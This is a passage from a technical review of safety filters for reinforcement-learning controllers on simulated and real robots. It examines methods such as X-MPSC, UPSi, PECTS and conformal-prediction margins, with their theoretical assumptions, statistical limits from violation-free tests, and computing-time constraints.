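The competing methods were PPO-Lagrangian, which limits expected cost; DH-RL, an earlier method that learns half-spaces without an ensemble; and Infoprop-Dyna, which uses an ensemble but has no safety mechanism. Infoprop-Dyna achieved the highest rewards on both tasks. Eisele and colleagues show the total failures only as curves.

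These counts leave out the initial recordings. The competitors had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but a real robot would have to go through this phase too. Eisele and colleagues collected the recordings without safety constraints, replacing every second action with a random one. For the Walker, the other actions came from a partly trained reinforcement learning controller with added noise. At 50 steps a second, 4 million steps would take about 22 hours, and a real robot would probably fall many times. The Walker needs so much data because the ensemble has to be accurate across a half-space of six-dimensional actions in each state.

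The certain set grew as intended on the cart, where the goal was far outside the initial data. The Walker learned a gait that wasn't in its recordings, but its certain set grew less than the cart's and its reward levelled off. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't yet explore efficiently in systems with many variables.

They also checked whether predictions inside the certain set were accurate. For the first five ensembles of one cart run, they compared predictions with the simulator's results on two grids of 6,561 states, using 32 actions in each state. Every prediction inside the certain set had an error below 0.01. Many predictions outside it were just as accurate, so the filter was stricter than necessary.

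Removing parts of the method one at a time showed that the encoding of the half-space mattered most. When the network had to output w and b directly, it never learned a reliable filter. Without the penalty on the length of u, the cart's filter was still safe but too strict, and rewards fell. Failures increased when all simulated runs began from ordinary starting states.

### What the controller learns from replaced actions

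When the filter replaces an action, the training program can store either the action the controller proposed or the one the machine carried out. The ensemble must be trained on the executed action. If the controller proposes accelerating and the filter brakes instead, storing the proposal would teach the ensemble that accelerating slows the machine.

The controller can be trained on either the action it proposed or the action executed after filtering. X-MPSC stores only the executed action and uses it to train both the ensemble and the controller. The real data then contains no results for the actions the filter blocked, so the controller may overestimate their value and keep proposing them. Runs simulated with the ensemble can correct this, but only where the ensemble is accurate.

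Dyna-SAuR stores the proposed action to train the controller and the executed action to train the ensemble. The controller then learns what each proposal leads to with the filter in place. However, this training doesn't discourage unsafe proposals. When the cart from the first section is 1.2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the filter turns any proposed acceleration into coasting, so proposing 1 m/s², 2 m/s² or no acceleration earns the same reward.

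Eisele and colleagues therefore subtract the distance between the proposed and executed actions from the controller's reward. The controller now loses 2 points for proposing 2 m/s² and none for proposing to coast. In principle, this doesn't lower the best achievable performance, because the controller can avoid the penalty by proposing the action the filter would have chosen, which the filter then passes unchanged.

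### When filtering costs no performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that would take the system out of its viable states, does not limit how well a controller can eventually perform. Many researchers have assumed that filters do limit this performance.

A perfect filter leaves safe actions alone, so any safe policy earns the same reward with it as without it. The filter also makes any unsafe policy behave safely, so the best reward possible with the filter is the best that a safe policy can earn without it. If a learning algorithm converges to the best policy in ordinary environments, it also does so with the filter in place.

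The theorem requires that every training run start in a viable state, that rewards be bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter not change over time. The same filter must also stay on after training. Safety here means that the probability of failure is exactly zero, which is usually impossible with unbounded noise.

Filters based on ensembles don't meet these conditions. They also block harmless actions, so the best policy they allow may be worse than the best safe policy. They change whenever the ensemble or the terminal set does, so the controller has to adapt to an environment that keeps changing. Dyna-SAuR reduces this problem by keeping the filter fixed while the controller trains. Even then, the theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes.

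Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds. In *Goal*, the car had to reach a target without hitting pillars or walls. In *Circle*, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square of walls. Their main filter worked like model predictive shielding, simulating a backup policy that had to bring the car safely to a stop.

With this filter, the car had no violations in 100,000 steps of *Goal* and 150,000 steps of *Circle*. Its final rewards on *Goal* matched those of the same learning algorithm without a filter. On *Circle*, its final rewards were significantly higher and it learned faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered car wasted time hitting walls, because driving faster earned more reward but made crashes more likely.

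According to the theorem, the filtered controller will match the best safe policy, so the higher reward on *Circle* probably means that the unfiltered controller had not found that policy. A second filter, which used a network's estimate of safety instead of a simulation, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered algorithms. Its final rewards were still competitive, which suggests that an imperfect filter needn't hurt performance. However, both filters learned from a simulator beforehand, so the experiments don't show how the controller learns when the filter's model has to improve at the same time.

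### Taking the filter away

The theorem covers only the combination of controller and filter. A controller that always trains with a filter may never learn to avoid danger by itself, because it never experiences the consequences of an unsafe action.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (*CBF-RL*, 2025) tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a room with randomly placed obstacles. The robot controlled its velocity directly, and the filter's handwritten barrier function was the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. They trained controllers with only the filter, with only a safety term in the reward, with both, and with neither. The safety term penalized proposed actions that broke the barrier condition or that the filter would have had to change a lot.

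Each controller then faced 1,000 random rooms. The table shows how often it reached the goal:

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety term only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The controller trained with only a filter did very well with the filter on, but without it did worse than a controller trained with no protection. The unprotected controller, unlike the filtered one, had lost reward for hitting obstacles during training.

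The safety term seems to make a controller safe by itself. In tests without the filter, training with the filter raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7% over 1,000 rooms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The filter's main benefits were faster learning and the absence of violations during training. Training with the filter may also make the controller more robust, because when Yang and colleagues added random errors to the robot's motion, the success rate was 91.7% with filter training and 87.6% without it. The best controller still failed in about 7% of rooms when tested without the filter, compared with 1% with it.

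Yang and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because noisy sensors and limited computing power make it difficult to run on a humanoid robot. But a controller's dependence on the filter matters even if the filter stays, because UPSi falls back on the controller's unchecked proposals when its plans run out. A controller trained with filtering alone may be particularly dangerous then. Penalizing corrections, as Dyna-SAuR does, should make the controller's proposals safer, although Eisele and colleagues don't report how their controllers behave without the filter.

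## What the guarantees assume and what the tests show

A controller that depends on its filter is only as safe as the filter. The evidence that PECTS and UPSi are safe consists of theorems and simulations. The theorems rest on assumptions that the experiments did not always meet, and a simulation without violations is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem.

### How likely PECTS is to leave the safe set

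The barrier condition in PECTS, with κ = 0.95, concerns only the expected value of the next h, so noise can still push the robot out of the region where h ≥ 0. Kaypak and colleagues derive an upper limit on the exit probability over K steps, assuming that the condition holds at every step. For Gaussian noise, the limit is

exit probability ≤ T + K·exp(−δ²/(2σ²))

T = (w/(λ + w))^(λ + w) · e^λ

λ = κ^K·h/δ

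w = S·σ²/δ²

S = (1 − κ^(2K))/(1 − κ²).

The barrier condition lets the expected h shrink by at most 5% per step, so if the current value is h, the expected value after K steps is at least κ^K·h. Noise has to remove this margin to cause an exit. The number σ bounds the standard deviation of h after one step, and S adds up the noise over K steps. S is smaller than K because the effect of an early disturbance also shrinks by 5% per step.

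The cutoff δ separates ordinary falls in h from extreme ones. T covers the chance that many falls smaller than δ add up to an exit, and the second term covers the chance of a single larger fall. The limit is valid for every positive δ, so one can try several values and use the lowest limit.

The older bound from Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) has no second term, and it requires δ to be at least as large as any possible fall in h. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so the only certain limit on the fall comes from the barrier network's output range of −1 to 1. This gives δ = 2, although σ is only about 0.0013 for the simulated car.

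For that car at h = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Steps | Time | κ^K | Older bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 s | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| 40 | 0.8 s | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1.0 s | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

Kaypak and colleagues plotted both bounds along one episode of the car's circle task. The older bound stayed near 1 throughout. The new bound was close to 0 when computed over 25 steps, but over 40 and 50 steps it rose whenever the car came near a wall. Both bounds used the true noise distribution, which is available in a simulator but not on a real machine.

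The factor κ^K makes the new bound weak over longer periods. A full episode of the circle task lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and 0.95^1000 is practically zero, so the bound is useless for a whole episode. Splitting the episode into 40 half-second pieces would give a total risk of at most about 4%, but only if h were at least 0.1 at the start of each piece, which the barrier condition does not ensure.

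A larger κ would help. With κ = 0.99, the bound for 50 steps from h = 0.1 would be about 0.0001. But the robot would have to keep further from obstacles. Standing still would satisfy the condition only when h is at least 0.13, instead of 0.026.

The bounds also apply to the learned barrier, which only approximates the real obstacles. They limit the risk of a collision only if h is negative in every unsafe state. They also require the barrier to stay fixed and the condition to hold at every step. The bounds therefore don't cover training, when the barrier keeps changing and the planner sometimes switches to its recovery mode.

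### When PECTS's model is wrong

PECTS checks the barrier condition with a learned model, but the exit-probability bounds require it to hold for the real robot. Kaypak and colleagues connect the two with

expected next h ≥ κ·h + Γ − L·(mean error + spread error).

Here Γ is the slack, the amount by which the action passes PECTS's check, and L is the barrier's Lipschitz constant. The mean error is the distance between the predicted and true average next states. The spread error is how much the model underestimates the noise, with noise measured as the square root of the total variance. The real barrier condition is guaranteed only if the slack is at least L times the sum of the two errors.

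The planner requires only that Γ ≥ 0, so it can choose an action with zero slack. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the unicycle robot moves 3 cm per step. If the model gets the speed wrong by 5%, the predicted position is off by 1.5 mm. With L = 1, the slack would have to be 0.0015 to cover this error, slightly more than the noise margin of 0.0013. If the error always pointed towards an obstacle and Γ were always zero, the expected h could fall to −0.03.

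The planner could require a larger Γ, but its size is hard to choose because the error limits have to hold in every state the robot visits, and Kaypak and colleagues don't estimate them. The choice is a little easier because the result applies to any ensemble member that checked the action, so only one of those members needs to be accurate.

### UPSi's theory and the filter in the benchmark

UPSi's tube theorem doesn't have the horizon problem that PECTS's bounds have, but it makes strong assumptions: the fused mean is unbiased, no network underestimates the noise, and the smoothness constants ℓ and ℓ_L are known. The theorem that the filter always finds a new plan also needs a third constant, which limits how fast the gain G changes between neighbouring states.

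Frauenknecht and colleagues dropped several of the theory's requirements for the benchmark against X-MPSC:

| Part of the filter | In the theory | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The tube covers all possible noise | The tube covers 40–95% of the predicted Gaussian noise |
| Curved dynamics | Extra margin from the smoothness constants | No extra margin |
| Certain set | Contains the whole tube | Contains the planned states and actions |
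| Terminal set | A backup controller keeps the machine inside | Convex approximation from successful plans |
| Constraints | The plan must satisfy all of them | The plan may break them at a high penalty |

Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifications break the formal guarantees. The benchmark results therefore neither test the theorems nor follow from them. Only the separate cart-pole check used the full tube.

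The condition meant to keep the whole tube in the certain set is also flawed. It requires a ball around the planned state and action to lie inside the certain set. The ball's radius is the tube's half-width multiplied by the limit on how fast G can change. If that limit is below 1, the ball is smaller than the tube, so the condition can hold while part of the tube lies outside the certain set.

Suppose G is 0.95 at the planned state and falls by 0.5 per unit of distance. With a threshold of 0.7, the certain set extends 0.5 to either side. If the tube's half-width is 1, the ball has a radius of 0.5 and just fits inside the certain set, but G is only 0.45 at the edge of the tube. The correct condition would require G at the planned state to exceed the threshold by 0.5, which is impossible here because G can't exceed 1. The filter would have to find a plan with a narrower tube.

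The benchmark sets the limit to zero and checks only the planned states, so the flaw didn't affect its results. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a cautious threshold can make up for this simplification. The threshold for the cart is 0.7, and whether that is cautious enough depends on how quickly G falls within the tube.

### Can a threshold on G rule out bias?

The theory assumes that the fused mean is exactly right on average wherever G meets the threshold. But the networks can still disagree there if the threshold is below 1. If five networks give five different answers, at least four are wrong, and their average is probably slightly wrong too.

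In the most favourable case, where the networks' errors are independent and average to zero, the typical error of the mean of five equally weighted networks is half their typical disagreement. This is up to about 0.17 of the noise's standard deviation at the benchmark's threshold of 0.9, and up to about 0.33 at its threshold of 0.7. Errors that all the networks share, such as those from worn brakes, add to this without lowering G, so no threshold, not even 1, can justify assuming zero bias.

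Frauenknecht and colleagues expect the bias to be negligible if the networks have enough capacity. That may often be true, and a small bias needn't ruin the method, because the tube could include an allowance for it, as it already does for curved dynamics. With one state variable, a range that covers 99% of the noise extends 2.58 standard deviations to either side, so an allowance of 0.33 standard deviations would make the tube about 13% wider. It is again hard to find an allowance that also covers the errors the networks share. Their disagreement doesn't reveal those errors, but measuring the model's actual errors might provide a suitable number.

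### Setting margins from held-out errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns measured errors into a margin. Engineers keep some recorded transitions out of training and calculate the model's error on each one. With 99 errors and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If a new transition comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the margin.

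With n held-out errors and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The method doesn't need Gaussian noise, an unbiased model or a correct variance, but a bad model gets a wide margin. An ensemble filter could use the method by dividing each held-out error by the predicted standard deviation and taking the margin from these ratios, instead of assuming the errors are Gaussian.

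The method requires the held-out and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the method to set the threshold for a shield that switches a robot to a fallback controller. If the trajectories are exchangeable, the shield has at most the chosen probability of accepting an action sequence that would spill a bottle.

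*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction for robots that see only camera images. One network compresses each image into a few numbers (5 or 12 in the safety tests), and another predicts how those numbers change. The conformal margin is an ellipsoid around each prediction. For a plan of T steps with a permitted failure rate of δ, each step is allowed a failure rate of δ/T, so the risks add up to at most δ. The planner then builds a tube from these ellipsoids, as UPSi does from its noise estimates.

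Nath and colleagues prove that the compressed states and the actions stay inside their tubes for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that every error during the run is exchangeable with the held-out errors and that the planner's tube handles every error within the ellipsoids. That tube uses a linear approximation of the model and does not allow for curvature.

Staying in the tube doesn't by itself guarantee safety, because another network classifies which compressed states are safe. Nath and colleagues calibrate that network separately, using images of known violations. Its permitted error rate applies to a randomly chosen image of a violation, but a planner searches for states that the network classifies as safe, so it may find the network's mistakes more often than the rate suggests.

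They tested the method on three simulated tasks with 35 trials each. An arm had to avoid certain joint angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. For comparison, they ran planners with the same safety network but no tubes:

| Task | Permitted failure rate | Safe trials with tubes | Safe trials without tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
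| Arm | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 10% | 94.3% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Rope | 40% | 100% | 69.4–77.8% |

The tubes made a large difference on the cube and the rope. This is good evidence that allowing for model error improves safety, but it doesn't confirm the stated probabilities. A state can leave the tube without breaking a constraint, so counting unsafe trials doesn't measure how often states leave the tube. For the rope, the permitted failure rate was so high that the guarantee would be weak even if the theorem were perfect.

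### A margin that changes the data

The held-out data in these tests came from controllers other than the new planner. A trained expert moved the arm, a scripted planner carried the cube, and randomly generated paths moved the rope. Nath and colleagues argue that these transitions are similar enough to those the new planner encounters. They also restrict the new planner to an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the held-out states.

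This check prevents the planner from visiting very unfamiliar states, but it doesn't make the data exchangeable. Suppose 95% of the recordings of a cart show gentle braking, with prediction errors of 1 mm, and 5% show hard braking, with errors of 10 mm. The 90% margin is then 1 mm. A safety filter brakes hard whenever the cart gets close to the wall, so the prediction errors there would almost always exceed the margin. A check on states wouldn't detect this, because the cart's position and speed could still be familiar.

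A margin that depends on the action would reduce this problem. Nath and colleagues trained one for the arm, but used an ellipsoid of fixed shape and size for the cube and the rope.

Data that initially match the controller may no longer match it once a conformal margin is added. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) adds such a margin to the conditions that keep a controller stable and safe, and assumes exchangeable data. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that this is circular. The margin changes the controller's actions, which change the states and errors that occur, and the original margin may no longer cover those errors.

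Their example has one state variable x, which must not fall below zero. The model predicts that x changes at a rate equal to the action u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. Engineers collect data with a constant negative action. In reality this raises x, so every run is safe.

With an action of −0.1, runs of one second and starting points spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 90% margin is about 0.31. Suppose the filter requires u + 0.2x ≥ 0.31. At x = 0.2, it replaces −0.1 with 0.27 to push x upwards, but the new action pushes x down at a rate of 0.32. About 32% of the runs leave the safe set within one second, although the margin was supposed to limit failures to 10%. A larger margin would cause more failures, because the filter would push harder in the wrong direction.

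The data in the example contain only one action, so they hold no information about what other actions do. An ensemble trained on varied actions would be unlikely to make such a crude mistake, but smaller errors of the same kind occur whenever a filter relies on actions that the earlier controller rarely took.

One remedy is to change the controller in small steps. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) developed this method for a car near a pedestrian who reacts to the car. Engineers start with a margin known to be wide enough, such as 2 m around the pedestrian's predicted path. They run the car with a fixed plan, measure how far pedestrians stray from the prediction and calculate a new margin. Before changing the plan, they widen the margin by the most that the change could shift the pedestrian's path. The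 2026 paper applies the same idea to barrier conditions with an inaccurate model.

This keeps the guarantee valid from one update to the next, but it requires a limit on how strongly the surroundings can react to the controller, which would be hard to establish for a pedestrian. The method also needs a lot of data. The formula in the 2025 paper requires at least 150 runs with the same plan to give 95% confidence that a margin holds in at least 90% of new runs, and about 15,000 to give the same confidence for 99% of new runs.

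Reinforcement learning changes its controller much faster. In the UPSi benchmark, the learning algorithm updated the controller 20 times for every step of the machine. A conformal margin would be more suitable after training, when the controller and filter stay fixed and engineers can collect new data with the pair they intend to use.

Another option is to reweight the held-out data to resemble what the new controller will encounter. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does this to correct for a policy chosen using the data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues caution that such methods usually have to estimate how much more likely each situation has become, and that errors in this estimate weaken the guarantee.

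### What zero violations rule out

Tests avoid many of these assumptions because they measure the whole system directly. But a test without violations doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each episode has probability p of a violation, the chance of n safe episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n.

If 1,000 independent episodes pass without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.3% per episode. An episode of the circle task lasts only 20 seconds, so a robot working for eight hours would complete 1,440 of them and, at that rate, have about four violations. Lowering the limit to one violation in a million episodes would take about three million episodes without a violation.

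PECTS's 1,000 safe test episodes in each setting weren't fully independent, because all five policies faced the same 200 episodes. A starting position that is easy for one policy is probably easy for the others, so the results contain less information than 1,000 independent episodes would. Based on only the 200 different episodes, the upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe episodes is about 1.5%.

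Both figures apply only to the five policies in the test. An engineer using the method will train a new policy, and its safety may depend more on the random seed than on the starting position. In that case, the relevant number of trials is five. Even if all five training runs produced a safe policy, the chance that a new run produces an unsafe one could be as high as 45%. Running more episodes with the same five policies wouldn't lower this limit.

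Combining settings lowers the upper limit on the share of unsafe runs somewhat. PECTS produced 30 policies without a violation across its six settings, which limits the average share of unsafe runs to about 10%. CRABS had no violations during training. Each of its training runs also counts as one trial, because the policy changes from episode to episode. Four safe runs on one task give a limit of 53%, and all 16 runs on its four tasks give 17%.

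The methods may fail less often than these limits allow, since a method that never fails would also produce five safe runs. But a handful of runs can establish little without other evidence. The same applies to *Pixels to Proofs*, where 35 safe trials out of 35 don't rule out a failure rate of up to 8%.

All such limits on the failure rate also assume that the machine will operate under the test conditions. Three million safe episodes in a simulator with new brakes would not establish a limit for a cart with worn brakes.

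### The case for imperfect filters

Researchers who build these filters don't usually claim more than this. Luo and Ma, for example, say that a complete proof might be extremely difficult for a method that relies on uncertainty estimates from neural networks. Frauenknecht and colleagues defend their simplified filter by arguing that it greatly reduces violations and requires little knowledge of the machine.

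A measured drop in failures is a good argument for using the filters to protect equipment during training. If a robot breaks a leg each time it falls, a filter that cuts falls from 100 to 10 prevents 90 broken legs, whether or not its theorem applies. The comparison requires only a fair test under realistic conditions, not zero bias or exchangeable data.

A tenfold reduction in the accident rate in a simulator is a poor argument for letting a machine work next to people, because an engineer needs an upper limit on that rate and the reduction doesn't provide one. It also doesn't justify removing other protection, such as an emergency stop or a mechanical barrier.

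The theorems can still be useful when their assumptions are in doubt, because some of them are easy to test while the machine runs. At every step, the filter predicts a range for the next state, and the sensors then measure that state. If the range should contain 95% of the outcomes, about 50 out of 1,000 should fall outside. If 150 do, the model is biased or underestimates the noise, and the filter needs wider margins even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

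## Computing time, system size and use on real machines

Comparing predictions with measurements takes almost no computing time, but finding a certified action can take too long for use on a real machine. This delay doesn't affect results in simulation because the simulator pauses while the filter calculates. A filter that needs ten seconds per action can therefore do well in simulation, but a real drone using it would crash long before the calculation finished.

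### The deadline for each check

The control period is the time between two commands, which is 20 milliseconds (ms) at 50 commands a second. Within that time, a computer has to read the sensors, run the controller, certify or replace its action and send the result to the motors.

If the filter finishes its calculation late, the result can be as bad as a wrong answer. Suppose the cart from the first section is coasting at 2 m/s and is 1 m from the wall, so h is exactly zero and the filter has to brake fully. If the calculation takes a whole control period of 0.1 seconds, the cart is only 0.8 m from the wall when the brakes engage and can no longer stop in time.

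A constant delay is fairly easy to handle. The filter can use its model to predict where the machine will be when the new command takes effect, and start the check from there. The prediction adds some uncertainty, and this method works only if the calculation always finishes in time. The longest computing time therefore matters more than the average. If a solver usually takes 15 ms but takes 60 ms on one step in 200, a machine with a 20 ms control period misses a deadline about every four seconds.

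If the solver doesn't finish in time, a planning filter can carry out the next action of its previous plan, as it does when it finds no plan. A one-step filter has no earlier plan to use, and passing the controller's proposal unchecked is risky, especially if the controller has learned to rely on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of this reliance on a simulated drone. A controller trained with a filter and a weak penalty for corrected actions earned an average reward of 213 out of 250 with the filter, but only 11 without it. With a penalty 100 times stronger, it earned 211 either way, though it still broke constraints without the filter.

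### Why planning with an ensemble is slow

According to Gronauer and colleagues, the time X-MPSC needs to certify one action is proportional to

M · w² · N³ · (states + actions + constraints)³,

where M is the number of networks, w is the number of neurons in each hidden layer and N is the horizon. The cubes come from the solver, which improves a plan in rounds and solves a set of linear equations in each one. The number of equations grows with the horizon and with the size of the system, and solving k equations generally takes time proportional to k³. Doubling the horizon therefore takes eight times as long.

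They timed the filter on the simulated pendulum, using one core of a 2.2 GHz processor. With five networks, 20 neurons per layer and a five-step horizon, one check took between 0.6 and 0.9 seconds on average. A single network took 89 ms, still more than four times the 20 ms available at 50 commands a second. The measured times also grew faster than the formula predicts:

| Change | Predicted increase | Measured increase |
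|---|---|---|
| Horizon from 3 to 12 steps | 64 times | 124 times |
| Neurons per layer from 20 to 100 | 25 times | 43 times |
| Networks from 1 to 10 | 10 times | 22 times |

One possible reason is that larger problems need more rounds, which the formula leaves out. The solver also started from scratch each time, though starting from the previous plan would probably have been faster.

To limit computing time, Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20 neurons per hidden layer. For a drone with 12 state variables and four actions, such a network has about 1,300 parameters, compared with about 48,000 for layers of 200 neurons. Frauenknecht and colleagues used layers of 16 neurons in the UPSi benchmark and 64 in their test of the full tube. One of UPSi's main assumptions is that the networks have enough capacity to represent the real dynamics, which is less likely to hold when they are kept small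 for speed.

The convex hull also adds computing time, which is why X-MPSC constrains only two state variables. In two dimensions, the hull of thousands of states is a polygon, usually with few sides. In 12 dimensions, the number of flat faces can grow with the sixth power of the number of states. Computing the faces takes time, and each one adds a constraint to the planning problem.

Even with this restriction, larger systems take longer to compute. Suppose each limited variable has an upper and a lower limit. The pendulum then has two state variables, one action and six constraints, for a total of 9. The drone has 12 state variables, four actions and 12 constraints, for a total of 28. By the formula, the drone's problem takes about 30 times as long to solve as the pendulum's.

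UPSi's solve times rose even more steeply. They averaged 0.04 to 0.10 seconds on the pendulum, 0.27 to 1.68 seconds on the cart with a pole and 10 to 26 seconds on the drone, depending on the training run. X-MPSC took 5 to 37 seconds on the same drone task. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that UPSi can run at up to 25 Hz on the pendulum, but this rate is based on the average solve time of the fastest run. The slowest run averaged 10 Hz, and individual steps may have taken longer than these averages.

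Training on the drone took 102,400 steps, or about 34 minutes of flight at 50 steps a second. At the reported speeds, a single solver would take 12 to 31 days to run that many checks. Frauenknecht and colleagues name slow convergence as one of UPSi's main limitations and leave hardware tests to future work.

The number of state variables doesn't fully explain these times. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also simulated a drone with 12 state variables, and their filter planned 20 steps ahead, compared with UPSi's nine. A training step, including the filter's optimization, took 12 to 15 ms. That is roughly a thousand times faster, though the computers differed.

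This gap probably has several causes. Their filter used equations of motion, which are quicker to evaluate than five networks, and a fixed bound on the model error instead of a covariance that changes with every planned action. They also used a solver designed for model predictive control. Such solvers can take advantage of each planned state depending directly only on the previous state and action, so computing time can grow roughly in proportion to the horizon instead of its cube. An ensemble filter could use a similar solver, so it could probably run faster than UPSi did.

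### Faster ways to check an action

For a drone with four actions, a one-step filter optimizes only four numbers, while a nine-step plan contains 36. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that filters based on barrier functions can be much faster than planning filters, but someone must first find a suitable barrier function.

PECTS simulates many action sequences instead of using a conventional solver. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of sequences, particles and steps, and a graphics processor can simulate many sequences at once. Kaypak and colleagues report no computing times, but with 500 sequences, 20 particles and two batches, a 25-step plan would need 500,000 network predictions every 20 ms.

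PECTS is also likely to be slowest when the robot is in most danger, because it starts another search each time one fails. An engineer would have to either reserve enough time for all the restarts and the recovery mode or cut them short.

Physics models have made simulated rollouts fast enough for real drones. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that simulates several backup policies in parallel, each 1.5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.01 seconds. On the drone's small onboard computer, one check took about 32 ms on average with 10 or 12 virtual moving obstacles. The drone received the obstacles' exact positions and speeds, so the test didn't include detection errors.

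The filter in *FastBridge* (2026) also simulates a backup policy with a physics model. It uses a three-dimensional map reconstructed from images to avoid obstacles. The drone had no collisions in four flights of about 36 seconds each. A control cycle took 34 ms on average and 72 ms at worst, and 7 of 4,092 cycles overran their deadline.

Another approach is to do most of the searching during training. Dyna-SAuR does this with its filter policy, which needs no plan while the machine runs. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025) uses a neural network to speed up predictive control of a quadrotor under safety constraints. This method took 9.6 ms on average on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots. On the same computer, ordinary predictive control with a short horizon failed to finish in time in more than 90% of trials. But when a filter is trained in advance, its decisions are only as good as the network's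 approximation.

### What simulated tests leave out

A fast filter can still fail if the real machine differs from the simulator. Sensor errors, unmeasured variables, delays, wear and new conditions each affect the check at a different point.

**Sensor errors** make the check start from the wrong state. X-MPSC and UPSi both begin each tube as a single point at the measured state. X-MPSC did this even in its experiments on a drone with noisy sensors.

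For the cart, even a good distance sensor can lead to much larger errors in h. If its readings are typically off by 1 cm and the computer calculates the speed from two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, the speed is typically off by 14 cm/s. When the cart is moving at 2 m/s, this changes h by about 14 cm. The filter can allow for this by starting the tube with an ellipsoid that covers the sensor error. A one-step filter needs a similar margin.

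*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) shows how a physical margin can help prevent collisions. In tests with a real ground robot, the learned barrier sometimes became slightly negative, possibly because of sensor noise or model errors, but the robot didn't hit anything because the filter treated obstacles as larger than they were. The same kind of filter also guided a small drone with only four laser sensors, in a demonstration rather than a statistical test. The drone had to rotate continuously to see its surroundings, and its map updated only ten times a second.

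**Unmeasured variables** can make errors persist. If the cart carries different loads that no sensor measures, its brakes slow it by different amounts in the same measured state. An ensemble trained on many loads treats this variation as noise, and UPSi's simpler tube assumes that noise is independent from step to step. But the load stays the same for a whole journey. If the load changes the speed by 0.01 m/s per step, the error after ten steps is 0.1 m/s, whereas independent noise of the same size would typically add up to 0.03 m/s.

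**Delays** outside the filter's calculation also matter. Commands in the *FastBridge* flights were typically 82 ms old and at most 153 ms, although a control cycle took only 34 ms on average. At 2 m/s, a drone travels 16 cm in 80 ms, almost as far as the smallest clearance in those flights, which was 17 cm.

A delay can also make the ensemble's one-step check fail. If each command takes effect one step late, the next state depends on the previous action, so the networks learn that the proposed action has no immediate effect. Adding recent commands to the state lets the networks learn the delay but makes the problem larger. A one-step filter would then need a higher-order barrier.

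**Wear** makes old data misleading. If the cart's brakes weakened from 2 m/s² to 1.8 m/s², new recordings would show the change, but X-MPSC and UPSi keep training on all their earlier data. If 90% of the recordings were made before the wear and 10% after it, a well-fitted network predicts an average of 1.98 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.06 m/s². The real value is three standard deviations below that average at every step.

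The training program could give recent data more weight or discard old data. It would also have to shrink the terminal set, since some states from which the cart could stop when its brakes were new are now irrecoverable. UPSi's theory doesn't account for this.

**New operating conditions** can change the dynamics faster than an ensemble can learn. *LBA-CBF* (2026) uses a physics model with only two unknowns, the sideways forces on a small drone. The filter considers 250,000 combinations of these forces in parallel, using three past steps. Even UPSi's small drone networks have nearly 1,000 parameters each, far too many to relearn from three measurements. In real flights, LBA-CBF kept the drone away from an obstacle while a load swung from a rope. The researchers then cut the rope in flight to test an abrupt change.

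### Trials with real controllers and robots

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested a planning filter on a real drone, a Crazyflie 2.0, using a linear model fitted to flight data. The filter planned ten steps ahead at 25 Hz, or 0.4 seconds. Only the simulations used equations of motion, although Frauenknecht and colleagues cite the work as a real-world success for planning filters with physics models.

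The drone had to follow a figure-eight path that extended beyond its position limits of 0.95 m from the centre. A motion-capture system measured its position, so this test also avoided most sensor problems. The researchers had trained the reinforcement learning controllers in simulation, some with the filter and some without, and flew each of five controllers five times with the filter on. Compared with training that used neither a filter nor a penalty for violations, training with the filter raised the reward by up to 20% and made the commands up to 35% smoother. Smoothness matters on a real machine because a controller whose commands the filter keeps correcting can make the motors jerk back and forth.

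The safety evidence from these flights is weaker. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report rewards and smoothness for the real drone, but their violation figures come from simulated training. The filter's theory also requires a bound on the model's error at every step. The largest error in the flight data was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so they set the bound at 0.052. They also let the filter relax the position, speed and angle limits at a penalty, which they found necessary for successful real flights.

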